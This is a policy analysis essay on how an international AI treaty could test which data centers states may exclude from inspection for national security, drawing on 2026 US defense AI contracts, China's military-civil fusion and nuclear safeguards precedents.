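# Eligibility tests for national security exclusions in an international AI treaty

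## What a national security exclusion is and where AI treaty proposals stand

A national security exclusion is a treaty right to keep a site, called an excluded site, out of routine inspection on security grounds. In a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), the sites would mostly be data centers, the buildings full of specialized chips on which developers train and run AI models. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use such buildings too, and few governments would let foreign inspectors into all of them. But a state or firm could relabel commercial AI training as national security work to escape inspection, so a treaty that grants the right needs an eligibility test, the condition a site must meet before a state may exclude it.

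### Two kinds of inspection, and three ways to limit them

Routine inspections happen on a regular schedule at declared sites, without any suspicion of a violation. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared facilities to check that states use civilian nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Cameras, radiation sensors and more than 23,000 seals do much of the monitoring between visits. A challenge inspection takes place when another party suspects a violation and requests an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for these.

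An exclusion removes a site from the regular inspection schedule. Negotiators must decide separately whether the site is still subject to challenge inspections. If it isn't, the other parties cannot inspect it.

The term "military exemption" is often used for arrangements that work quite differently. A treaty may leave military AI outside its scope, in which case none of its limits bind the armed forces and an army can train an enormous model without violating the treaty. A treaty may instead cover military AI but let states exclude particular sites from inspection. The limits still apply at those sites, so training a forbidden model there is a violation, but other parties must learn of it from satellites, informants or intelligence work.

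Managed access is the mildest of the three. The site stays subject to the treaty, and inspectors visit under limits that protect secrets, such as covers over equipment or restricted routes. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty included a similar but stricter arrangement. Inspectors at former missile plants could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but they could not enter the vehicles or the plants. This let the other side check whether missiles were leaving without exposing the host's secrets.

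In negotiations, a delegation that fears what inspectors might see on a screen or in a server rack has made a case for managed access, but not yet for exclusion.

### What states want to protect

AI inspection can intrude further than counting missiles. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a state must report any sizable training project before it starts and include all the training code and data. An intelligence agency's data could be intercepted messages or satellite images, and a rival would learn from the selection alone what the agency is looking for. The draft provides for supervised access, logs and a ban on copying or removing data, and its commentary lists classified data and trade secrets among the things these rules should protect. A cautious agency may doubt that the rules would be enough, since inspectors can remember what they have read.

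Site layout is also sensitive because it can show an attacker where to aim. The same draft calls for a register of the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in each sizable cluster, along with the connections between them, which would also reveal how much computing power a military has. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that consolidated chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable, but a defense ministry would be unlikely to agree. The 1991 START I treaty on strategic nuclear arms offers a precedent for handling such information with care, since it had a classified agreement on the exchange of coordinates and site diagrams.

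Firms also have secrets to protect, and Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) warn in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that states might try to use a monitoring organization to get at the technology of leading AI laboratories. This concern is legitimate but commercial, and a treaty that accepted commercial secrecy as a ground for exclusion would exclude nearly everything worth inspecting.

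### How much one site can do

A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its behavior. It includes the long first phase, in which a model learns from very large datasets, and later rounds of fine-tuning, but not inference, which is running a finished model to answer questions. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A site's computing capacity can be given in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Scher and colleagues put at 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. Dividing a run's FLOP by the site's capacity in operations per second gives the time the run takes.

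Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. They assume that the chips do useful work half the time and use 8-bit numbers, which roughly double their speed. The other rows of the table scale these figures in proportion, which somewhat overstates the speed of the largest clusters, since chips lose efficiency when very many work together.

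| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Ease of finding the cluster, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Probably hard |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy |

For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do that much arithmetic in about eight hours.

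Exclusions matter more for AI than for most technologies under arms control because a single wrongly excluded building can hold an entire frontier project (one developing the most capable models of the day). The product is also easier to move than the output of a hidden chemical plant, which has to be shipped in drums. Trager and colleagues note that a model is essentially a digital file, which anyone who holds it can copy exactly and carry on an ordinary storage device, and that running a model takes far less computing power than creating it.

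The table also shows that a rival's intelligence service can find the most important sites even if they are excluded. At a very large data center, an exclusion hides how the chips are used. Power draw, heat and network traffic give outside observers only limited clues about this, and Scher and colleagues think that real assurance would need some mix of cameras, mechanisms on the chips and inspectors in the building.

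### AI agreements in December 2026

No existing treaty provides for AI inspections. The closest the United States has to a national commitment is the White House Accord of September 29, 2026, which President Trump signed with six AI firms, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering whether to give it legal force. Even then, it would bind American companies only to their own government. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

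After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI for November, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement has no bearing on who may inspect a data center.

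The United Nations addresses civilian and military AI in separate resolutions. The UN General Assembly's resolution of August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. Its preamble limits both to "the non-military domain". The panel's assessments may not prescribe policy, the dialogue lasts up to two days a year, and neither has the power to inspect. The General Assembly's resolution of December 2024, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024), excludes civilian AI. It encourages states to exchange views but creates no inspections.

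A mixed site, a data center that runs both military and commercial workloads, falls partly under each resolution, and neither subjects it to inspection. This does no harm as long as the UN only holds discussions. A treaty that kept the same division and added inspections would have to classify every large data center as military or non-military.

Agreement has also become harder to reach. The UN General Assembly adopted the August 2025 resolution without a vote. In November 2026, the United States and the European Union objected to a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. A UN committee still approved it, but only 79 states voted in favor, while 57 voted against and 47 abstained, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Separate talks on autonomous weapons produced an agreement the same month, but it left open whether future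 measures would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the agreement's weakness to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. White House adviser Michael Kratsios stated the American position in a New Delhi speech quoted by Common Dreams: "we totally reject global governance of AI".

### Civilian AI only, or every cluster

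Treaty design therefore remains a matter for researchers, and two of their proposals stand at opposite ends on military sites.

Trager and colleagues would govern civilian AI first and leave military AI to a separate process. They propose an International AI Organization that certifies jurisdictions instead of firms, much as the UN's civil aviation agency audits national aviation regulators. Each state would regulate its own AI companies, and the organization would check whether that oversight met a minimum standard. Other states would refuse goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also withhold specialized chips from those jurisdictions. Because domestic regulators deal with the firms, the design reduces the risk that foreign inspectors will take secrets.

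Trager and colleagues give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, private firms lead the field. In 2022, US firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested roughly $3 billion. Second, civilian regulation looks feasible because the leading AI states were already debating domestic rules. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, so civilian rules should not have to wait for it. They also call military AI an urgent problem and want states to work on it in parallel. They expect monitoring methods that work on civilian systems to be useful for military ones later.

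The feasibility argument is good, but the definition of civilian AI is a problem. The proposal counts AI as civilian unless its developers worked "under the direct authority of the state" on something sensitive, such as a military or intelligence system. Elsewhere, Trager and colleagues say that the distinction depends on the context in which someone applies the technology. A model that a private firm builds independently and then sells to an army is civilian under the first definition but military under the second. A state that wanted to shield a commercial project would choose whichever definition suited it. The argument from private leadership is also limited to present conditions, as Trager and colleagues concede with the words "at least for now". Rules that bind only civilian AI give developers a reason to move their work under state authority.

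The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is based on the belief that artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could cause human extinction whoever builds it. If so, a treaty that covered only civilian AI would make no sense. The draft covers every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, whoever owns it, and counts chips as one cluster if they share a location, are connected by fast links or work together over a network. Each state would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared facilities and register them, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. On-site verification would be continuous.

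The draft divides training runs into three bands by the amount of compute they use. States and firms may carry out runs below 10^22 FLOP without reporting them. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing at the facility. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and lowers that threshold to 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement. A technical body can grant exceptions for activities it considers safe. The draft's examples include self-driving vehicles and medical technology but not military work. Sensitive military sites get less intrusive verification instead of an exclusion.

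Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses. The ban is severe, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A fixed threshold also becomes less strict over time as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, so after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what once took 27 times as much. To address this, the draft includes limits on research and a procedure for changing the thresholds. Scher and colleagues admit that it does not solve the lack of political will, and they list the leak of sensitive information through verification among its risks.

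Their strongest argument against a civilian-only treaty is that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist today but may appear once governments grasp what advanced AI means for their power. Still, a treaty that major military powers would sign is likely to fall between the two proposals, covering military computing but excluding some sites from routine inspection. Its effectiveness would then depend on the test for which sites are eligible for exclusion.

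### Four questions for any eligibility test

**Can outsiders observe the fact the test depends on?** Purchase records and electricity use provide evidence of how many chips a site has, but there is very little evidence of what a computation is for. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain frontier AI development in ways that can be verified and independently audited, but an auditor can confirm only what leaves evidence.

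The state that wants the exclusion, the other parties, or a technical body could decide whether a site passes. Even a test based on observable facts is of little use if the state with the most to hide makes the final decision. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can act, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

An eligibility test can tolerate some uncertainty about the facts if cheating means giving up most of what the cheater hoped to gain. Signing a form means giving up almost nothing, whereas a firm that hands a commercial data center over to the army may lose control of its chips, staff and customers.

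The amount of training that one wrong exclusion could hide depends on the site's computing capacity and how long it runs. On the assumptions behind the table, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, several hundred times the level at which the draft bans training. Small sites also pose a risk, since 1,000 H100-equivalents could perform nearly 8 × 10^24 FLOP in the same period, more than twice what DeepSeek-V3 required.

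## How commercial training could be relabeled as military work

Relabeling is easier with AI than with missiles or nuclear material because examining a trained model shows little about whether it was built for commercial or military use. The only civilian product that resembles a long-range missile is a space rocket. Uranium is a closer comparison because the same centrifuges can enrich it for a power plant or a bomb, but inspectors can measure the enrichment level. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5% uranium-235, while a weapon usually needs about 90%. No one has a comparable measurement for telling a commercial training run from a military one.

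Commercial training could be relabeled as military work because the long first phase, pretraining, produces a general model that can serve a chatbot, a programming assistant or an intelligence agency. Developers or users adapt the model to particular needs later, through fine-tuning or through the documents and instructions they give the finished model. An inspector who watched all of pretraining would see mostly web pages, books and code, and would learn little about the eventual buyers, whom even the firm may not know yet.

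Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, calls the boundaries of military carve-outs porous at best when a technology is inherently dual-use. Cheverton worries that civilian rules will spill over into defense. Relabeling crosses the boundary in the opposite direction, by bringing commercial work under a military exception.

US procurement policy aims for this overlap. In a January 9 memo, the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, set a target of giving its staff the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. That leaves little time to train and test a separate military model, so staff will mostly get the commercial model or a version of it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source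 AI, but allows them to customize or develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

### Frontier models on classified networks

In July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained by suing the government. The firms agreed to provide access to their best language models. The Pentagon could give them test datasets and briefings on missions and threats to guide development. One stated hope was for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. A state that wanted to exclude a firm's main training site could cite that phrase as proof that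 the firm's flagship model is a defense project.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* (Department of War) lists eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the approval covers networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was also adding special versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform.

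Anthropic is missing from the May list. The firm had insisted on contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused them and designated the firm a supply chain risk. A senior Pentagon official told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other vendors by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The two sides were still in court. If a treaty had made a defense contract the condition for exclusion, Anthropic's training sites might have qualified in 2025 and stopped qualifying in 2026, even if the training itself had not changed.

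OpenAI has published more about its agreement than most companies. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reaches the models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own safety filters, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances assist. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement. The published terms cover the use of finished models, not where OpenAI trains them or on which chips, so they don't support a claim that an OpenAI training cluster is a military site.

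The unpublished terms may differ, and outsiders have struggled to find out whether they do. In March, The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not released the contract itself. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had provided "virtually no details" about its contracts with AI firms.

A contract can be weak evidence, as a dispute over one clause shows. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document under which OpenAI would test and refine "Mission Models" designed for national security. The document defined these as models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was only a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected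 the phrase. The section on Mission Models in a later contract update is fully redacted. Inspectors from a rival state would also struggle to establish what was agreed unless the treaty gave them access to signed contracts, and even then they would have to match the contract to a particular training run.

The Pentagon has also considered model training that is military in the strict sense. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes talks about letting firms train special versions of their models on classified material such as surveillance reports. Training would take place in accredited data centers. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance.

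This is about the strongest case for secrecy in AI training, but it covers only the classified stage. The plan starts from a copy of an existing model that was already pretrained elsewhere on unclassified data. A state could therefore protect the classified stage in a separate building and leave the pretraining site open to inspectors.

### The computing facilities in NSPM-11

NSPM-11 adds government demand for secure data centers to the demand for models. Trump gave officials 90 days, until early September 2026, to draw up a roadmap for the computing needs of national security agencies. The roadmap should include new "advanced AI computing facilities with the appropriate high security requirements" and a range for testing AI, if Congress provides the money.

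The memorandum does not specify who would own or operate these facilities, or whether they would train models or only run them. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes them as intended "to run future AI systems at scale". That suggests inference, though a press office may not have chosen the word "run" as precisely as a treaty would require.

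Private firms will probably play a large part. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz observe that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own. Consistent with this, the Pentagon's January memo calls for using the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into AI. A privately owned facility with military security requirements and several customers would be a mixed site from the day it opened.

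High security is also a poor sign of military use. Under NSPM-11, defense and intelligence agencies must offer willing firms help in protecting their most advanced AI, including staff vetting and better physical security for data centers. A purely commercial training site could therefore have vetted staff, hardened walls and NSA advice to keep rivals from stealing the model, and it would look much like an intelligence facility from the outside.

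The memorandum's definitions would not help a treaty drafter either. It defines the "national security enterprise" as the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems "or otherwise serve a national security role". The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, is also meant to develop national security uses, partly with private firms. If a treaty used a definition this wide, a state could exclude a good deal of ordinary scientific computing.

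### Four routes to an exclusion

Only a state can claim an exclusion, so a firm cannot relabel its training as military work without its government's help. Their interests often coincide. The firm escapes reporting duties, limits on training and the risk that inspectors will learn its secrets. The state may get a more capable model than its rivals have, and does not have to disclose it. But firms and governments can also disagree, as the Anthropic dispute shows.

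The easiest way to relabel commercial training is to attach a defense contract to a run that the firm would have carried out anyway. A ministry pays for early access or for a later fine-tuned version, and the state declares the whole run a defense project, although the training itself does not change. The firm gains most, because it keeps the model and its customers, while the ministry gets a product it could probably have bought later. The contract does not have to be large. The $200 million ceiling on each of the 2025 agreements is far less than the private investment that the Pentagon hopes to draw on.

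The same arrangement can be legitimate. A ministry may commission a training run because no commercial model does the job, and the developer may change the data or design to meet the ministry's needs. Knowing whether the run would have gone ahead in the same form without the contract would help distinguish the two cases, but when a run has several backers, even the firm's managers might disagree about this.

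A firm could make the relabeling look more substantial by selling or leasing its data center to the defense ministry and staying on as operator. If a second agreement gives the firm back most of the chip-hours, the computing would remain mostly commercial. The firm gets secrecy and perhaps cash, and the state gets a site it can call its own and commandeer in a crisis. The risk to the firm is that the ministry will use its new rights. Contractors already run government-owned sites for legitimate reasons, including the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so a private operator at a military site does not prove that the work is commercial. Commercial data centers on military bases make it even harder to tell which work is military.

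A state could shield a large commercial data center from inspection by placing a small military workload in it, without changing its ownership or arranging a special training run. The defense ministry rents some capacity, and the state argues that inspectors cannot enter without seeing military secrets. The firm gains a great deal for little effort, as does a state that already dislikes foreign inspectors. Most such arrangements are probably innocent, since armed forces rent cloud computing for the same reasons as everyone else. The suspicious part is usually the size of the area the state wants to close or the choice of location. For example, a ministry should have to explain why it moved a modest workload into the country's largest training campus when a smaller building would do.

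A state can truthfully describe a model's training as military even if the model is later sold. During training, the defense ministry pays, the site is secure, and officials intend to use the model. A year later, the firm may put it on the market. The firm gains a product, and the state recovers some of its costs and strengthens its industry. Unless the treaty has an exit rule, under which inspection applies again when a model leaves an excluded site, outside inspectors never examine the training.

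Classified data limits this somewhat. A model trained on intercepted messages may reproduce them, so an agency would be reluctant to release it. But developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and a copy from before the classified stage contains no secrets. Whether the firm may sell that copy depends on its contract. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) traces tensions between the Pentagon and AI developers in late 2025 over intellectual property and permitted uses. A firm that keeps broad rights can sell the model later even if it did not originally plan to. Governments have often released military technology for civilian use, most famously satellite navigation, without being suspected of deception.

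An eligibility test makes more sense if it depends on facts about the site and leaves bad faith to the rules on penalties. A treaty that punished only deliberate evasion would require proof of intent, but documents seldom show intent and officials can deny it. A large training run that escapes inspection also does the other parties the same practical harm whether or not the evasion was deliberate.

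### Military-civil fusion in China

Military-civil fusion is China's program for getting the defense sector and the civilian economy to share technology, staff and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of a new commission to direct it in 2017. The government's 2017 AI development plan called for converting civilian AI research to military use and military research to civilian use, and for the two sectors to share resources for innovation.

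Taken at face value, the policy would let Beijing claim a military role for almost any large data center, and the claim might be sincere. Selling a military model to civilian customers would count as a success under the policy. Other governments could cite the same policy to argue that none of China's sites is truly civilian. But the policy doesn't establish either conclusion for a particular data center. It is evidence of what leaders want, and only evidence from the site could show how far a given firm shares its chips with the army.

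US procurement in 2026 creates a similar overlap between commercial and military AI. *Drawing the Line* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes commercial models, cloud infrastructure and operational data as increasingly interconnected within US classified networks. It also notes that the military may acquire generative AI without labeling it a weapon, for instance as a plugin or part of a workflow. A Chinese negotiator could use these points to argue that American commercial data centers are military sites.

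Chinese firms have less room than American ones to refuse their government. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms and fought the consequences in court. It is hard to imagine a Chinese AI firm openly fighting the army in this way, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations to support state intelligence work. A test that relied on firms to resist or expose their own government's false claims would therefore work less well in China than in the United States. Relying on firms would be unwise even in the United States, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

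### The example of Party A

Suppose Party A, a state that has joined an AI treaty, has 10 million H100-equivalents. One firm runs a campus with 500,000 of them. The defense ministry buys 10% of the campus's chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip used for one hour), and the firm uses the rest to train a commercial model. Party A wants to exclude the whole campus.

| Computing capacity | H100-equivalents, on average | Share of campus | Share of Party A's total |
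|---|---|---|---|
| All of Party A | 10,000,000 | n/a | 100% |
| Whole campus | 500,000 | 100% | 5% |
| Bought by the defense ministry | 50,000 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Commercial training | 450,000 | 90% | 4.5% |

For every unit of capacity the ministry uses, the exclusion would remove nine units of commercial training capacity from routine inspection. Those 450,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in less than a day, even if they ran far less efficiently than the earlier table assumes.

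The 10% figure doesn't specify how the ministry's work is arranged. The ministry might have 50,000 chips to itself in a locked hall, in which case inspectors could visit the other halls without seeing military secrets. It might instead have the entire campus for 2.4 hours a day, or the firm's scheduling software might send military jobs to whichever chips are free. If the chips are shared, Party A has a better argument that no part of the campus is safe to show. But the firm and the ministry choose the arrangement, and they have a reason to mix military and commercial work if doing so qualifies the campus for an exclusion.

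Party A may be acting honestly. Its ministry may need a lot of computing power at short notice, buy it from the largest supplier and worry about what a foreign engineer could see. But the same facts would fit a scheme in which the firm offered the ministry a discount so that the state could close the campus to inspectors. Prices, contract dates and the ministry's other options would help distinguish the two. Party A has 9.5 million H100-equivalents elsewhere, so the ministry could probably find 50,000 of them in a building of its own, though moving classified work takes time and money.

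If the other parties object that 10% is too little to justify closing the campus, Party A can change its paperwork without changing the calculations the chips do. The ministry could order a military version of the commercial model and describe the remaining 90% of the chip-hours as development work. It could buy the campus and lease most of it back to the firm, or call the model military until training ends and then let the firm sell it.

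## Exclusions decided by the state alone

Under the weakest eligibility test, the treaty would name a ground for exclusion, such as national security, and let Party A decide which of its sites met it. The closest precedents come from nuclear safeguards, the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes on civilian nuclear material. The United States, the United Kingdom and India have accepted safeguards on terms that let them choose what to leave out.

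### The US list of eligible facilities

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, but does not require this of the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers. According to the State Department's history *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected during the negotiations because they feared that inspections would disrupt their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets while American competitors went uninspected. President Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open all US nuclear activities to the IAEA, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain announced a similar offer two days later.

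The resulting agreement entered into force in December 1980. It repeats Johnson's phrase without defining it. Instead, the United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities "not associated with activities with direct national security significance", and the IAEA selects which ones to inspect. The United States may add or remove facilities at any time "as it deems appropriate". It must give notice before removing a facility the IAEA has already selected, except in exceptional circumstances.

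The exclusion clause contains no phrase such as "in the opinion of the United States". Taken alone, it leaves room for an outsider to dispute whether a facility has links to security activities and whether the significance of those activities is direct. But the United States can also remove a facility from the list without giving a reason, which makes such a dispute nearly pointless.

The first list had more than 200 facilities. By July 2008 it had about 265, and more than 300 had been on it at some point, according to *International Safeguards* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants. The IAEA has inspected very few of them. The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* page counts twelve NRC-licensed facilities since 1980, while another NRC page counts thirteen, including six commercial power reactors and five fuel plants. Hanks's *IAEA Safeguards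 at United States Commercial Nuclear Facilities and Locations* lists five facilities under selection at the time, four of them under a protocol that mainly requires reports.

### How the Pentagon applies the exclusion

The Additional Protocol, which the United States signed in 1998 and brought into force in 2009, gives the IAEA more information and wider access. The U.S. version adds a national security exclusion to the standard text. Congress stated in *22 USC 8101* that under this exclusion the United States will neither allow inspection of locations and activities of direct national security significance nor declare any information about them, so the IAEA may never learn that an excluded site exists.

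The Department of Defense's *Application of the National Security Exclusion* (2019), an instruction for Pentagon staff, defines the exclusion as a "unilateral right" of any lead agency with security interests at stake. The lead agencies include the Pentagon, the CIA and the Department of Energy. The instruction also stretches the word "direct" to cover any space that the Pentagon has ever owned, leased, funded or used, if the space is "occupied by, or associated with" national security or homeland defense. This includes research, supply and infrastructure. The Pentagon can also exclude a facility with no military role if inspectors there might gain access to a defense site nearby.

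A reviewing office that lacks essential facts about a facility must exclude it until the office has them. The same default applies when officials cannot settle a disagreement before an inspection deadline. This makes sense if the only aim is to protect secrets, because no one can take back what an inspector has learned. In an AI treaty, however, it would reward poor record-keeping, since a ministry that did not know which of a firm's chips had run the ministry's jobs would have to exclude them all.

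The instruction restrains officials in some ways. They must use managed access "to the maximum extent possible" before they turn to exclusion, finish reviews of the list within 60 days, and approve declarations that have no direct link to defense. But other American officials enforce these rules, and the IAEA has no part in the process.

### Why this did little harm

The United States could have this much discretion because the NPT already allowed it nuclear weapons. The agreement does not limit what the United States does with its nuclear material, so making plutonium for warheads at an excluded plant does not violate it. The agreement was meant to show Japan and West Germany that American firms carried a similar burden, and safeguards at a sample of commercial plants were enough for that. The IAEA could not have afforded much more, since full safeguards at every eligible plant in the United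 States and Britain would have doubled its safeguards budget. Australia and others therefore proposed concentrating on plants of advanced design or commercial sensitivity.

The United States has also used its discretion to let inspectors in. After President Clinton promised in 1993 to open surplus military material to safeguards, it placed highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford under IAEA inspection. In July 1983 it had listed a new centrifuge enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, where inspectors then had unannounced access to the centrifuge halls. It took the plant off the list two years later because the Department of Energy had canceled the project and moved the nuclear material out. The agreement would also have allowed the removal for a less innocent reason, so a similar removal under an AI treaty would look suspicious.

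An AI treaty that limited training by every party would be different, because an excluded site could hide the training that the treaty forbids. Its parties would be more like Japan, which promised not to build nuclear weapons. The NPT does not let states that made this promise choose which of their peaceful nuclear plants come under safeguards.

### British withdrawals from safeguards

Britain accepts safeguards "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only" under its current agreement with the IAEA, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2018). This wording is slightly tighter than the American wording. Britain may delete a facility from its list at any time, but only for national security reasons and with advance notice. The list covers "facilities or parts thereof", so Britain can keep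 one building on a site under safeguards and leave out another. As in the American case, the government decides for itself whether its reasons qualify.

Britain may also withdraw nuclear material from safeguards after notifying the IAEA, a right it has had since its first agreement in 1978. For years it kept the details secret. In Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, a minister admitted that some withdrawals had been permanent but refused to elaborate. Another minister said in Hansard (1990) that publication would not be in the public interest.

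Hansard's *Safeguards Agreement* gives a total of 571 notifications since May 1979. Seventy involved plutonium, and a minister assured Parliament that these were small samples or temporary transfers with no net loss to safeguards (Hansard, 1994). By July 1998 the total had reached 591 (Hansard, 1998). Most were temporary or involved materials such as depleted uranium, which is used to shield radioactive sources.

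In 1998 Britain kept its legal right to withdraw nuclear material from safeguards, but promised to withdraw only small amounts unsuitable for explosives and to publish the withdrawals. The statement, in the IAEA's *Communication Received From the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1998), also gave for the first time the size of the stocks Britain held outside safeguards. These included 7.6 tonnes of plutonium, of which the government had concluded that it no longer needed 4.4 tonnes for national security. Britain had cut its planned number of warheads, so the surplus does not prove that the original national security claim was false. But that surplus, more than half of the excluded plutonium, had stayed outside safeguards until the government chose to review its needs.

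Recent withdrawals have been small. *Withdrawals for 2025 (from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025)*, published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), lists 29 notifications. Twenty-six covered 408 kilograms of depleted uranium in shielding containers, which defense sites borrowed while replacing spent radioactive sources. The other three involved about five grams of material in total, none of it enriched uranium. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2018 (from 1 January 2018 to 31 December 2018)* includes 1.6 grams of highly enriched uranium for radiation detectors. These figures are good evidence of restraint, but the restraint comes from a policy that a later government could drop without amending the agreement.

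A temporary withdrawal would be far more dangerous in an AI treaty than under nuclear safeguards. When Britain returns plutonium to safeguards, inspectors can weigh it to check whether any is missing. Training an AI model doesn't use up chips, so inspectors couldn't detect it by counting the chips that were returned. The trained model is a file that may already be on another continent.

### India's choice of civilian reactors

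India has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT. In July 2005 the United States agreed to reopen civilian nuclear trade with India, and India committed to separating its civilian and military facilities and putting the civilian ones under safeguards. The separation plan, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (Ministry of External Affairs, India, 2006), offers 14 of India's 22 thermal power reactors, including some under construction, for safeguards by 2014. Four of the 14 were already under safeguards. The plan would raise the share of thermal power capacity under safeguards from 19% to 65%.

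Unlike the American and British agreements, India's plan states its criteria. The main one is whether safeguards on a facility would harm India's national security. A facility also stays off the civilian list if it is in a "larger hub of strategic significance", even if it does no strategic work itself. Connection to the public electricity grid does not make a reactor civilian. The ministry calls the choice "solely an Indian determination", and India also keeps the sole right to decide which future reactors are civilian.

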